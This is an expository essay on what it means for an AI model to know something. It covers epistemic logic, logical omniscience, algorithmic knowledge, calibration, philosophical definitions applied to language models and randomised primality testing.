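# What an AI model knows: statements it can derive and beliefs inferred from its behaviour

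## Two ways to say what a machine knows

People who work with artificial intelligence often say, for example, that a chess program knows the rules or that a chatbot knows the capital of Germany. Philosophers have argued about what knowledge is since Plato, and since the 1950s logicians have studied formal rules for sentences of the form "a knows that p", a field called epistemic logic. Most of this work is older than language models, the programs that write text in reply to text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before saying that a language model knows a statement, one has to decide what would count as evidence that it does. There are two main ways to decide this.

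Suppose a program receives a very large whole number, and we want to determine whether it knows that the number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. We could look at what the program can compute. On a derivability account, a system knows a statement if a specified finite procedure, run on the system, yields that statement. We could also look at how the program would act, including whether it uses the number where only a prime will do, as in making some encryption keys, and what odds it would take on a bet that the number is prime. On an inferred-belief account, belief is a state that an observer attributes to a system because it explains and predicts the system's behaviour.

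The two can disagree about a smaller number such as 1,597, which is prime. A program can prove this by checking that none of the twelve primes from 2 to 37 divides it, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 40. The program needs all twelve divisions to answer "yes", so if it may do only ten, it reaches no verdict. A derivability account therefore has to name both a procedure and a budget, the amount of computation the procedure may use.

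Now suppose that the program contains this division routine but never calls it, and makes keys only from a fixed list of primes that omits 1,597. The routine would return "yes" in twelve steps, so the program knows that 1,597 is prime on a derivability account that uses the routine, but its behaviour would give an observer no reason to attribute that belief to it. A second program has no division routine to run and makes keys from any number that ends in 7. An observer could explain its choices by saying that it believes 1,597 is prime and also believes, falsely, that 1,587 is, though "it picks numbers ending in 7" may be the better explanation.

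Children show something similar. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) considers whether a four-year-old knows that the order of addition doesn't change the sum. She could not state the rule or understand it if she heard it, but she would not expect a stack of books to grow taller when shuffled.

### Truth in every possible state

The standard definition of knowledge in epistemic logic uses possible worlds, the different ways things might be. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world that the agent's information does not rule out. This definition comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* shaped the field, and it mentions neither procedures nor behaviour.

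The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has an example about a yard that may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it, the hen always clucks, and the dog never barks. The clucking rules out the two worlds without a hen. Of the two that remain, one has a dog and one does not. So Zoe knows that there is a hen, and she does not know whether there is a dog. In symbols:

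w ⊨ Kₐφ if and only if w′ ⊨ φ for every w′ such that w Rₐ w′

Here w ⊨ φ means that φ is true in world w, Kₐφ means that agent a knows φ, and w Rₐ w′ means that the agent, when in w, cannot rule out w′.

The definition works well for hens but fails for mathematics, as we can show in three lines. Suppose that an agent knows φ and that ψ follows logically from φ.

1. Since the agent knows φ, φ is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out.
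2. Since ψ follows from φ, there is no world in which φ is true and ψ is false.
3. So ψ is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out, and by the definition the agent knows ψ.

The agent thus knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which logicians call logical omniscience. Mathematical truths are the extreme case. "1,597 is prime" holds in every possible world, so every agent knows it, even one that cannot divide. The same three-line argument works with "believes" in place of "knows". Hintikka held that attributing any such attitude divides the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*.

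Hintikka recognised this problem in the same book. He wrote that we cannot infer that someone knows q just because they know p and q follows from it, since the person "may fail to see that p entails q". His first remedy was to change the terms. If a person knows p, he called q "defensible" and its denial "indefensible". Critics replied that calling a statement "indefensible" treats a limit of the person's reasoning as a fault in the statement. The idea of implicit knowledge remains useful. It covers everything that follows from an agent's information, including what the agent could never work out.

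Derivability accounts try to solve this problem, and they tend to fit how mathematicians already talk. Aaronson compares 2^43,112,609 − 1, the largest known prime in 2011, with "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". The phrase also specifies exactly one prime, but no mathematician would claim to have broken the record by writing down that phrase. His explanation is that we have a fast method for producing the digits of the first number but no method that we can prove is fast for the second.

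Speed also depends on the question. Aaronson gives an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker: most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few can quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. A derivability account can allow for this, because multiplying and factoring are different procedures. Whether a person "knows the factors of 1,591" then depends on which procedure is meant.

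Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four repairs:

- List the statements that the agent knows, and let the list leave out some of their consequences.
- Require that the agent be aware of a statement as well as having information that guarantees it.
- Put the statement to a knowledge algorithm, a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?", and count the statement as known if it answers "Yes".
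- Let the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic or arithmetic fail.

Aaronson dismisses the bare list as vacuous because it doesn't explain how or why anyone knows what is on it. Halpern and Pucella prefer impossible worlds for describing a person, Alice, who has no idea whether a number n is prime. She seems to consider two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is composite, and one of the two is impossible. They argue that an algorithm describes her poorly because she is not using any particular one, and "knows that n is prime" would have to mean "knows it as tested by a particular algorithm". This objection is much weaker for a program, because we can often say exactly which algorithm it runs, which makes the qualification informative. The difficulty with impossible worlds, as Halpern and Pucella admit, is that it is not always clear which ones to include.

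### Belief, credence and calibration

Alice may also think that n is probably composite. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. Roughly, someone with a credence of 0.7 would regard 70 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true.

In the standard possible-worlds models, the probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. An arithmetical statement such as "n is prime" is true in all of these worlds or in none, so its probability must be 1 or 0. These models therefore cannot represent a credence of 1/3, the figure that Halpern and Pucella use. Adding impossible worlds allows such a credence, but then the probabilities of a statement and its negation need not add up to 1.

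The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* distinguishes high credence from outright belief, which is closer to being sure. Someone who considered Hillary Clinton the favourite in 2016 was fairly confident that she would win, but may not have believed it outright. Knowledge requires more than belief. Almost all philosophers agree that nobody can know something false, and most deny that a true belief is enough. A man who becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Traditionally, knowledge also requires justification, which is a proper basis for the belief.

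The philosopher Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that this addition is not enough either. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described a similar case some twelve centuries earlier. Travellers see a mirage, walk towards it, and happen to find water under a rock at that spot. Their belief that there was water there was reasonable, but it was true only by luck.

What people say, what they can answer and what they do may also differ. Walter comes home to find that his house has burned down and says "I don't believe it", but then he telephones his insurance company, which is better evidence of what he believes. In a case from the philosopher Colin Radford, Albert thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gives the right year for the death of Elizabeth I and gets most of the other answers right. Albert knows the date if the procedure is to ask him and write down his reply. An observer who sees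 how little he trusts that reply has a weaker case for saying he believes it. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it, while other philosophers credit him with a tacit belief.

Once a system has credences, or at least states probabilities, we can compare them with the facts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements are true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many statements a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are true. A forecaster that gives 90% to each of ten statements, of which only seven are true, is overconfident on those ten. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, because a single statement is either true or false.

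A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 25 are prime, so a forecaster who gives each number a 25% chance of being prime is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell 97, a prime, from 98. A second forecaster looks only at the last digit. Of the 40 numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, 23 are prime, and of the other 60 only 2 and 5 are, so this forecaster gives each number in the first group a 57.5% chance and each number in the second about 3%. These forecasts are equally well calibrated and much more informative. A third forecaster checks each number by division and gives every prime 100% and every other number 0%. The logically omniscient agent of the standard definition does as well as the third without doing any division, so testing its confidence in arithmetic against the truth would be pointless.

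### What a language model computes

A language model is a mathematical function. The numbers that determine its behaviour, often many billions of them, are called weights. In training, developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing, then adjust them further using tasks and people's judgements of the model's answers. The weights don't change in ordinary use.

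A user supplies a prompt, the text the model responds to. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and it can produce different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 0.9, and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the two together have probability 0.72.

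A model's next-token probabilities are probabilities of text and need not be credences. After the prompt "Is 1,597 prime?", a model might give 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "It", which could be the start of "It is prime". One can also ask the model how likely it is that 1,597 is prime. The figure it writes is its reported probability. The model produces this figure token by token, like any other text, and it may not match the credence that best explains the model's choices.

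Between the prompt and the output, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers called internal activations. Researchers who can run the weights themselves can record these activations and look for patterns that separate true statements from false ones. Many current models also generate text before they answer, which is called thinking. A model that thinks can, for example, write out twelve divisions before it replies, which gives it far more computation to draw on than if it had to reply at once. The length of the thinking is therefore part of the computation budget.

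A language model's weights contain no labelled list of known statements, and usually nobody can point to a routine that tests for primes. In this respect the model is more like Alice than like the program with the division routine. A researcher who wants to define the model's knowledge by what it can derive has to choose the procedure, and different choices can give different answers about what it knows.

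### Five philosophical definitions, applied to models

Researchers often make such choices without much argument. In a common test, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model that correctly answers "Berlin" may get a paraphrase of the sentence wrong. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapts five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models.

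| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p together with everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false | Crispin Sartwell |
| Justified belief | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a rationale for p that people can inspect | Robert Nozick |
| Knowledge as primitive | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Timothy Williamson |
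| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only an aim at truth causes the belief | Linda Zagzebski |
| Predictive accuracy | p and the relevant statements that belief in p brings with it probably meet the true-belief test | J. L. Austin |

Here, a model "believes" p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives to p. The definition uses a comparison because a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

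The first definition brings back logical omniscience. It requires the model to believe everything that p implies, and in classical logic any statement implies every mathematical truth. Taken literally, the definition means that a model could not know that Berlin is the capital of Germany unless it also believed that 1,597 is prime, and likewise for every other prime. Fierro and colleagues propose testing a sample of the implied statements, which makes the definition usable but much weaker. The last definition covers only relevant statements and requires only probable success.

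They tried several of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the true-belief test. It passed the justified-belief test because it could set out correct steps from the features of mammals to the conclusion that platypuses are mammals. It also passed the predictive-accuracy test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time. This was one illustrative example, and the failure depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim about every mammal. Many people would give the same four answers, and most of us would still say they know what a platypus is.

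The virtue definition is the hardest to apply, because nobody has settled what it would mean for a model to aim at truth. Even so, when Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with the definition. Asked whether the language models of 2024 knew anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no.

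The entry for Williamson needs a correction. Fierro and colleagues describe his view as relativist, with truth relative to the agent, and their translation has no condition that p be true. On its most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson holds that knowledge is too basic to break down into belief plus other ingredients, but he still holds that what is known is true, so a false output could never count as knowledge. In the survey, 84% of the philosophers rejected the "primitive" definition, but they may have been responding more to the translation than to Williamson's view.

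Williamson's view differs from an inferred-belief account, though the two are easy to confuse because neither defines its central state by a list of conditions or a derivation. Williamson treats knowledge as the more basic concept and explains belief through it, so that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. An inferred-belief account is about what evidence entitles an observer to attribute a belief to a person or a program. One could accept both, or accept the second and still define knowledge as justified true belief. The difference matters for testing because an attributed belief can be wrong and an attributed credence can be too high, whereas knowledge in Williamson's sense is never false, so there is nothing in it to calibrate.

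Behaviour can also mislead an observer, as the program that favoured numbers ending in 7 showed. Some philosophers have proposed conditions for attributing beliefs to language models. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2025) propose four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They do not accept a single verbal report as enough, so if a model answers "yes" when asked whether 1,597 is prime, that answer alone does not justify attributing the belief to it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes up their proposal.

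## Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Suppose a program is meant to keep sending a message over an unreliable network until it knows that the message has arrived. Its designers will usually make it stop when it receives an acknowledgement from the recipient. The program may have enough information to stop earlier, for example if it receives data from a third machine that could only have been sent after the message arrived. On the possible-worlds definition, it then knows that the message has arrived. But its code has no step that infers this, so it keeps resending.

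In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), the computer scientists Halpern, Moses and Vardi argued that an agent can base its actions only on what it has computed. They therefore proposed a derivability account, in which an agent explicitly knows a statement if its own algorithm returns "Yes" when given that statement. They kept the possible-worlds definition for implicit knowledge.

### An algorithm inside the agent

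In their model, each agent has a local state at every moment, which holds everything the agent has access to. The local states of all the agents, together with the state of their surroundings, make up the global state. Two global states look the same to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The model splits the local state into two parts, written (A, ℓ), where ℓ is the agent's data, such as the messages it has received, and A is its algorithm. The algorithm takes a statement and the data, always halts, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Each kind of knowledge then gets its own operator:

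Kᵢφ is true if and only if φ is true in every global state that looks the same to agent i as the actual one

Xᵢφ is true if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

K stands for implicit knowledge and X for explicit knowledge. The program that tests 1,597 by division explicitly knows that the number is prime if its budget is twelve divisions. If its budget is ten, its algorithm returns "?" and it lacks this explicit knowledge. It implicitly knows that 1,597 is prime in both cases.

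"No" means that the agent does not know the statement, not that the statement is false. For example, Zoe cannot tell whether there is a silent dog in the yard. The correct answer is "No" if we ask whether she knows that there is a dog, and also if we ask whether she knows that there is no dog. A "?" means that the algorithm could not work out whether she knows, perhaps because it ran out of time.

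The definition of X ignores this difference, since "No" and "?" both count as a lack of explicit knowledge. That seems a mistake for practical purposes, because more computing time may turn a "?" into a "Yes", whereas a correct "No" will stand until the agent gets new information. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, reply in a footnote that there may be reasons to distinguish the two answers and that the logic can be extended to do so. The 1994 paper already included an extra operator that can do this, under which an agent is "aware" of a statement if the algorithm returns either "Yes" or "No". If an agent does not explicitly know a statement, the algorithm must have returned "No" if the agent is aware of it and "?" otherwise.

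Halpern and colleagues include in each of the agent's states the one algorithm that the agent uses, so that it doesn't have to choose between programs. For any statement, either a program that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No" gives the right answer about whether the agent knows it. But an agent that can run both still can't tell whether it knows the statement, because it doesn't know which program to trust. The algorithm in the state can change as the agent learns.

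The split between data and algorithm also separates knowing that from knowing how. A novice at blackjack typically looks at the cards on the table and applies a simple rule. A card counter has better data, because they also remember the cards from earlier rounds, and uses a better algorithm to decide whether to draw. The boundary between data and algorithm is partly a matter of choice. For example, a decryption key can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure.

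An agent can now know p and "p implies q" without knowing q. Suppose that the algorithm simply looks up each query in a list with two entries:

- 1,597 is prime.
- If 1,597 is prime, then 7 does not divide it.

The algorithm returns "Yes" for both of these entries. Given "7 does not divide 1,597", which is not on the list, it returns "?". The agent therefore explicitly knows the two entries but not the obvious conclusion. Implicit knowledge would include that conclusion because it includes every logical consequence of what the agent knows. The algorithm runs separately on each statement, and the definition does not require any logical relation between its answers.

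Halpern and colleagues point out that if A can be any algorithm that halts, there are no interesting laws about explicit knowledge taken by itself. They do find one link between the two operators, which is that an agent always implicitly knows whether it explicitly knows something. This is because A's answer depends only on A and ℓ, which are the same in all the states that look alike to the agent.

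### Sound algorithms and mistaken ones

The definition so far allows an algorithm to return "Yes" to a false statement. If it answers "Yes" whenever it is asked whether a number ending in 7 is prime, then by the definition the agent explicitly knows that 1,587 is prime, although 1,587 is divisible by 3. X therefore need not be knowledge in the ordinary sense. Halpern and colleagues write that X as they define it "is a notion of belief", and they see no harm in that because agents do make mistakes. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* (2006), also concedes that such algorithms arguably provide belief, and he keeps the word "knowledge" only to match the earlier papers.

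To get back to knowledge we have to restrict the algorithm. An algorithm is sound if its definite answers are always correct. In full, for every statement and every state of the system:

- if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", then the agent implicitly knows φ;
- if A(φ, ℓ) = "No", then the agent does not implicitly know φ.

If an agent with a sound algorithm explicitly knows φ, then φ is true in every state that looks the same to the agent as the actual state. The actual state is one of these, so φ is true. The division routine is sound because it returns "Yes" only after ruling out every possible prime factor.

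Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always returns "?" never gives a wrong definite answer. We might also want the algorithm to be complete, meaning that it always returns "Yes" or "No". But if an algorithm is sound and complete for all statements, explicit knowledge coincides with implicit knowledge, and logical omniscience returns. A useful algorithm usually gives definite answers for some statements and returns "?" for others. For example, a program that makes encryption keys needs definite answers about the numbers it is considering, but can return "?" for everything else. Halpern and colleagues associate soundness with rationality, because a rational agent would not want to act on wrong information, and completeness with expertise, because an expert has to say "?" less often.

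Whether an algorithm is sound depends on the situations it is used in, and we have to establish its soundness separately. A short proof shows that trial division is sound. Nobody has such a proof for a language model's "Yes", so we can only compare the model's answers with the facts and count the errors.

### Deriving facts from rules

Some earlier work on limited reasoners fits this framework. In 1984 Hector Levesque proposed a logic of explicit belief, which applies to a database that has been told some sentences and then receives a query. Ideally the database would answer "Yes" exactly when the query follows from those sentences, but nobody knows a fast way to check this in general. Levesque defined a narrower relation that a program can check quickly for sentences in a certain standard form. Whenever this relation holds, the query follows. In the 1994 framework, this gives a sound but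 incomplete algorithm that answers "Yes" when the relation holds and "?" otherwise.

Kurt Konolige's 1986 deduction model gives an agent a base set of sentences and some rules of inference. The agent believes whatever it can derive from the base with the rules. The 1994 framework of Halpern and colleagues treats the base as data and the rules as the algorithm. This works only if the base is finite and a program can always decide whether a sentence follows from it by the rules. Konolige also allowed rules for which no such program exists, but the 1994 framework excludes them because its algorithms have to halt.

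Pucella combines derivation from rules with the possible-worlds account of implicit knowledge. The agent explicitly knows φ if φ can be derived from its observations by its rules, and the algorithm searches for such a derivation. The observations also supply Konolige's base sentences. The account allows observations to be unreliable unless we add the assumption that they are reliable.

His main example is an eavesdropper who intercepts encrypted messages. The eavesdropper can take messages apart, and can open an encrypted message with the right key, but cannot break the encryption. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described such an adversary in 1983, and researchers who analyse security protocols still use their description as the standard one. In words, the rules are:

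- Anyone who receives a message has it.
- Anyone who has an encrypted message and the key that opens it has the contents.
- Anyone who has two messages joined together has each of them.

Suppose the eavesdropper intercepts a red box containing a secret message and a blue box containing the key to the red box. The boxes stand for encryption. The eavesdropper then also intercepts the key to the blue box. The derivation goes as follows:

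1. The eavesdropper has both boxes and the blue key, by receiving them.
2. The blue key opens the blue box, so the eavesdropper has the red key.
3. The red key opens the red box, so the eavesdropper has the secret message.

Without the blue key, the derivation stops at the two closed boxes, and the eavesdropper knows only implicitly, not explicitly, that it has the secret message. In the formal model, an agent "has" a message if the message is part of anything the agent has received, even in encrypted form. The red box contains the secret in every state in which the eavesdropper has intercepted the same things, so "the eavesdropper has the secret message" is true in all of them.

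A definition of secrecy must therefore require that eavesdroppers lack explicit knowledge of the secret. If it required them to lack implicit knowledge, merely intercepting an encrypted message would break the secret. Implicit knowledge is still useful for describing the honest parties. For example, we may want a protocol to guarantee that Alice knows that the eavesdropper, Eve, cannot compute her secret. We can write this as K_Alice ¬X_Eve φ, where K is implicit knowledge, X is explicit knowledge, and φ means that Eve has the secret.

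Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, write the search as a program. It collects every key it can extract from the intercepted messages, uses these to look for more keys, and repeats until it finds no new ones. Then it looks for the secret in each message, opening whatever it can. It returns "Yes" if it finds the secret and "?" if it doesn't. They prove that the answer is "Yes" exactly when the rules yield the secret, and that the eavesdropper then has it.

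Rules alone can be an awkward way to model what an eavesdropper can learn. Suppose a protocol has an agent send out its secret key one bit at a time. The rules above include no way to join bits into a key, so they wrongly imply that the key is safe. Adding a rule for joining bits makes the eavesdropper too powerful, because it can then build every possible key once it has received a single 0 and a single 1. Halpern and Pucella instead add a step to the algorithm that checks whether the recorded bits make up the key, which changes the eavesdropper's abilities without changing the definition of knowledge.

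Where rules work, we can infer more about explicit knowledge from them than from an arbitrary algorithm. Pucella shows how to turn each rule into a law. For example, if a rule derives q from p and "p implies q", then any agent that explicitly knows both premises also explicitly knows q, and the gap in the two-entry list disappears. Under such rules, new observations also never invalidate an old derivation, so the agent never loses explicit knowledge by learning more. That is fine for an eavesdropper collecting keys, but not for an agent that should sometimes change its mind.

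### Who chooses the algorithm

The person who builds the model supplies the algorithm, and could choose one that makes the agent know almost anything. In their comparison of the four repairs for logical omniscience, Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite set of statements, there is a model in which the agent explicitly knows those statements and no others. The proof picks an algorithm that returns "Yes" only to the statements in the set. Such an algorithm amounts to the bare list that Aaronson dismissed as vacuous.

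Halpern and Pucella reply that anyone who uses such a model "must explain where the algorithm is coming from". They also describe a case in which the approach is a poor choice. Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message, but does not know or care what method Eve uses. Alice would do better to consider some worlds in which Eve has read the message and others in which she has not, and to give each group a probability.

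I think this reply is adequate for an ordinary program, where the algorithm is in the code and anyone can run it to check a claim about what the program knows. It is less convincing when a researcher has to construct the algorithm. For example, a researcher could ask a language model whether a statement is true, using a particular wording, let it write up to a thousand tokens, and count the statement as known if the last word is "Yes". The wording and the token limit are then parts of the algorithm, and another researcher could reasonably choose differently. Others can check the claim that the model knows the statement only if the researcher publishes these choices with it.

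### When the answer depends on chance

The eavesdropper might also guess keys at random. Whether it can read a message then depends on luck, and X would be true on one run and false on the next. Halpern and Pucella handle this by making the algorithm's coin tosses one of its inputs. For a given sequence of heads and tails, the algorithm always gives the same answer, and the probability of a "Yes" is the total probability of the sequences that lead to one. They considered giving such statements a probability instead of a truth value, but decided against it, partly because the answers to different queries may be correlated. The probability that the agent explicitly knows p and the probability that it explicitly knows q therefore do not determine the probability that it explicitly knows both.

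Guessing keys is still sound, because a wrong key doesn't decrypt the messages, but it hardly helps. If the intercepted messages use one of 2^56 possible keys, the number in an old American encryption standard, then a bound that Halpern and Pucella prove gives a million guesses less than a one in 30 billion chance of helping the eavesdropper.

Other randomised algorithms make mistakes. Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and he cannot inspect it. His algorithm for the statement "the coin is double-headed" tosses the coin once and returns "Yes" for heads and "No" for tails. If the coin is fair, the algorithm wrongly returns "Yes" half the time. To calculate the probability that the coin is double-headed given a "Yes", Bob needs a prior, the probability he gave to the coin being double-headed before the toss, and he may not have one.

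Halpern and Pucella therefore measure something that needs no prior. The weight of evidence that an observation o gives to a hypothesis h is

w(o, h) = P(o if h is true) / [sum of P(o if h′ is true) over all the hypotheses h′]

The hypotheses must cover every possibility without overlapping. For Bob's coin there are two:

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer if the coin is double-headed | 1 | 0 |
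| Probability of the answer if the coin is fair | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight for "double-headed" | 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 | 0 |
| Weight for "fair" | (1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3 | 1 |

A "No" settles the matter, because a double-headed coin cannot land tails. A "Yes" favours "double-headed" by two to one.

These weights should not be used as probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, a companion paper by Halpern and Pucella, gives an example in which the coin is drawn at random from a barrel of one billion fair coins and one double-headed coin. If the coin then lands heads 20 times in a row, the weight for "double-headed" is about 0.999999, because a fair coin does this only about once in a million tries. But the probability that the coin is double-headed is only about 0.1%, because the barrel held so many fair coins.

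We also cannot always add weights as we would add probabilities. Suppose that someone tosses either Alice's coin or Bob's, and it lands heads. Bob's coin is fair, while Alice's is either double-headed or lands heads three times in four. The weights are 4/9 that Alice's coin was tossed and is double-headed, 1/3 that Alice's coin was tossed and is biased, and 2/9 that Bob's coin was tossed. Adding the two weights for Alice's coin gives 7/9. If her coin were certainly double-headed, its weight would be only 2/3, even though it would be more likely to land heads. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* takes this as a sign that the sum is not the right measure.

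To get a credence, we have to combine the weight with a prior. If w is the weight for a hypothesis against its negation and p is its prior probability, then by Bayes' rule

probability after the evidence = wp / [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

If p is 1/2, the result is w. Bob should therefore have a credence of 2/3 after one "Yes" if he started out thinking the two kinds of coin were equally likely, and some other credence if he did not.

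Halpern and Pucella replace soundness with reliability to describe algorithms that make mistakes. An algorithm is (α, β)-reliable for a statement if it returns "Yes" with probability at least α when the statement is true and at most β when it is false. If the algorithm always gives a definite answer, its "Yes" has a weight of at least α/(α + β). Bob's algorithm is (1, 1/2)-reliable, which gives 2/3 again. For a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm, the weight is at least 0.999. A "Yes" raises a prior of 1% to about 91%, but a prior of 0.1% only to 50%.

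### A test for prime numbers

Division is far too slow for the very large primes used in encryption. Programs can instead use a randomised test that Michael Rabin published in 1980. To test a number n, the program picks a random whole number a between 1 and n − 1 and does a calculation with a and n that either proves n composite or lets it pass. A prime always passes. If n is composite, at least half of the possible choices of a will prove it, and mathematicians call these choices witnesses.

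To test 1,591, the program raises a to the power 795, half of 1,590, and finds the remainder on division by 1,591. If 1,591 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 1,590. With a = 2 it is 156, so the program has shown that 1,591 is composite without finding either of its factors, 37 and 43. Only 18 of the 1,590 possible choices of a would have let 1,591 pass the test.

An algorithm that returns "Yes" when n passes one round is (1, 1/2)-reliable, like Bob's, so a "Yes" has a weight of at least 2/3. Repeating the test with a new random value of a each time makes it more reliable. In the worst case, a composite number passes each round with probability 1/2, so it passes ten independent rounds with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Ten passes then have a weight of 1/(1 + 1/1,024), or about 0.999, but this weight alone does not show that the number is almost certainly prime.

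Whether it is depends on where the number came from. Suppose the program picks numbers of 434 digits at random, of which about 1 in 1,000 are prime. In 1,024,000 such numbers we can expect:

- 1,024 primes, all of which pass;
- 1,022,976 composite numbers, of which one in 1,024, or 999, pass.

So 2,023 numbers pass, and 1,024 of them are prime. After ten passes, the program should therefore be only about 51% confident that its number is prime. After twenty passes, it could be about 99.9% confident, since we would expect only about one composite number to pass.

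A "Yes" from a reliable algorithm is therefore evidence, and we need a prior to turn it into a credence. We can estimate the algorithm's reliability by running it on any mix of numbers already known to be prime or composite. Its calibration, however, depends on the mix. In the worst case above, a program that reports 51% after ten passes is well calibrated on random 434-digit numbers. On a list in which half the numbers are prime, it would be badly underconfident, because about 99.9% of the numbers that pass would be prime.

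If there is no agreed prior, Halpern and Pucella suggest working backwards to the prior we would have to accept before acting. In the worst case, someone who wants to be 99% sure after ten passes must be willing to assume a prior of at least 9%. The calculation makes this assumption explicit but doesn't establish whether it is reasonable.

Another difficulty arises when Alice tests one particular number. The formula for the weight requires a probability of passing if the number is prime and another if it is composite. But her number is prime in every possible world or in none, so one of the two hypotheses is true in no possible world. The model then gives "prime" a weight of 1 or 0 whatever the test does. As Halpern and Pucella admit, the basic framework still assumes that Alice is logically omniscient. They fix this by adding impossible worlds. In one world her number is prime, and in the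 others it is composite, with a different number of witnesses in each. A "Yes" then again gives "prime" a weight of at least 2/3. This does not determine how much credence Alice should give each world before she runs the test.

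## Knowledge as everything a machine would list

A knowledge algorithm has to stop and answer. The mathematician Samuel Alexander (2020) proposed a derivability account without this requirement in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*. It applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. On this account, such a machine knows a sentence of arithmetic if it would eventually output that sentence after receiving the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know."

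Epistemic Arithmetic (EA) is a formal language for statements about whole numbers that also has a symbol K, read as "I know that". The machine can therefore list both 1 + 1 = 2 and K(1 + 1 = 2). Here K(φ) is true if the machine would list φ, whereas Halpern and colleagues used K for implicit knowledge.

Logicians have proved theorems about "knowing machines", but when Alexander mentioned these theorems to AI researchers, they asked what it would mean for a machine to know something. To answer them, he proposed defining a machine's knowledge by how it responds to a command.

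### An obedient machine with unlimited time

The definition applies to an idealised machine, which Alexander compares to the frictionless plane in physics. He assumes that:

- the machine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output, and an ordinary program could compute that output;
- it understands everyday English and obeys commands;
- it never tires or makes an arithmetical slip, and it has unlimited memory and time.

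The machine receives no further information after the command, so the list reflects only what it knew at that moment.

The definition looks circular because it uses the word "know" to define knowing. Alexander replies that the word occurs only inside the command, and the machine's response depends on how the machine understands it, whatever philosophers decide it means. In his example, Bob holds out a red card and a blue card to Alice and tells her to quickly pick the "blurple" one. Bob has privately defined "blurple" as the colour of whichever card she picks. This definition is odd but not circular, because Alice has never heard of it and it cannot affect her choice. The reply works only if the machine is separate from the person who applies the definition, and Alexander accepts that nobody can apply it to themselves.

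This answers the charge of circularity, but it makes the definition depend heavily on the machine's own idea of knowledge. Alexander proves that an obedient machine counts as knowing exactly the sentences it knows in its own sense of the word. One machine might list only what it had already worked out and then stop, while another with the same abilities might list everything it could ever prove. Alexander considers this flexibility an advantage, because a definition of knowledge as the contents of "Memory Bank 35" in one machine would be useless for a machine without that memory bank.

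### Listing and deciding

A program can list a set if it eventually prints every member and never prints anything else. It can decide a set if, given any candidate, it always stops and correctly answers whether the candidate belongs. A program can do both for the primes, but some sets can only be listed, the standard example being the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

Peano arithmetic is a set of axioms for the whole numbers. One axiom is x + 0 = x. Infinitely many others are axioms of induction, one for each property that the language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A program can list the theorems by checking every finite string of symbols, shortest first, to see whether it is a correct proof, and printing the last line of each proof it finds. If a sentence has a proof, the program will eventually print it. If it has none, the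 program runs forever without printing it, and no amount of waiting shows that no proof exists.

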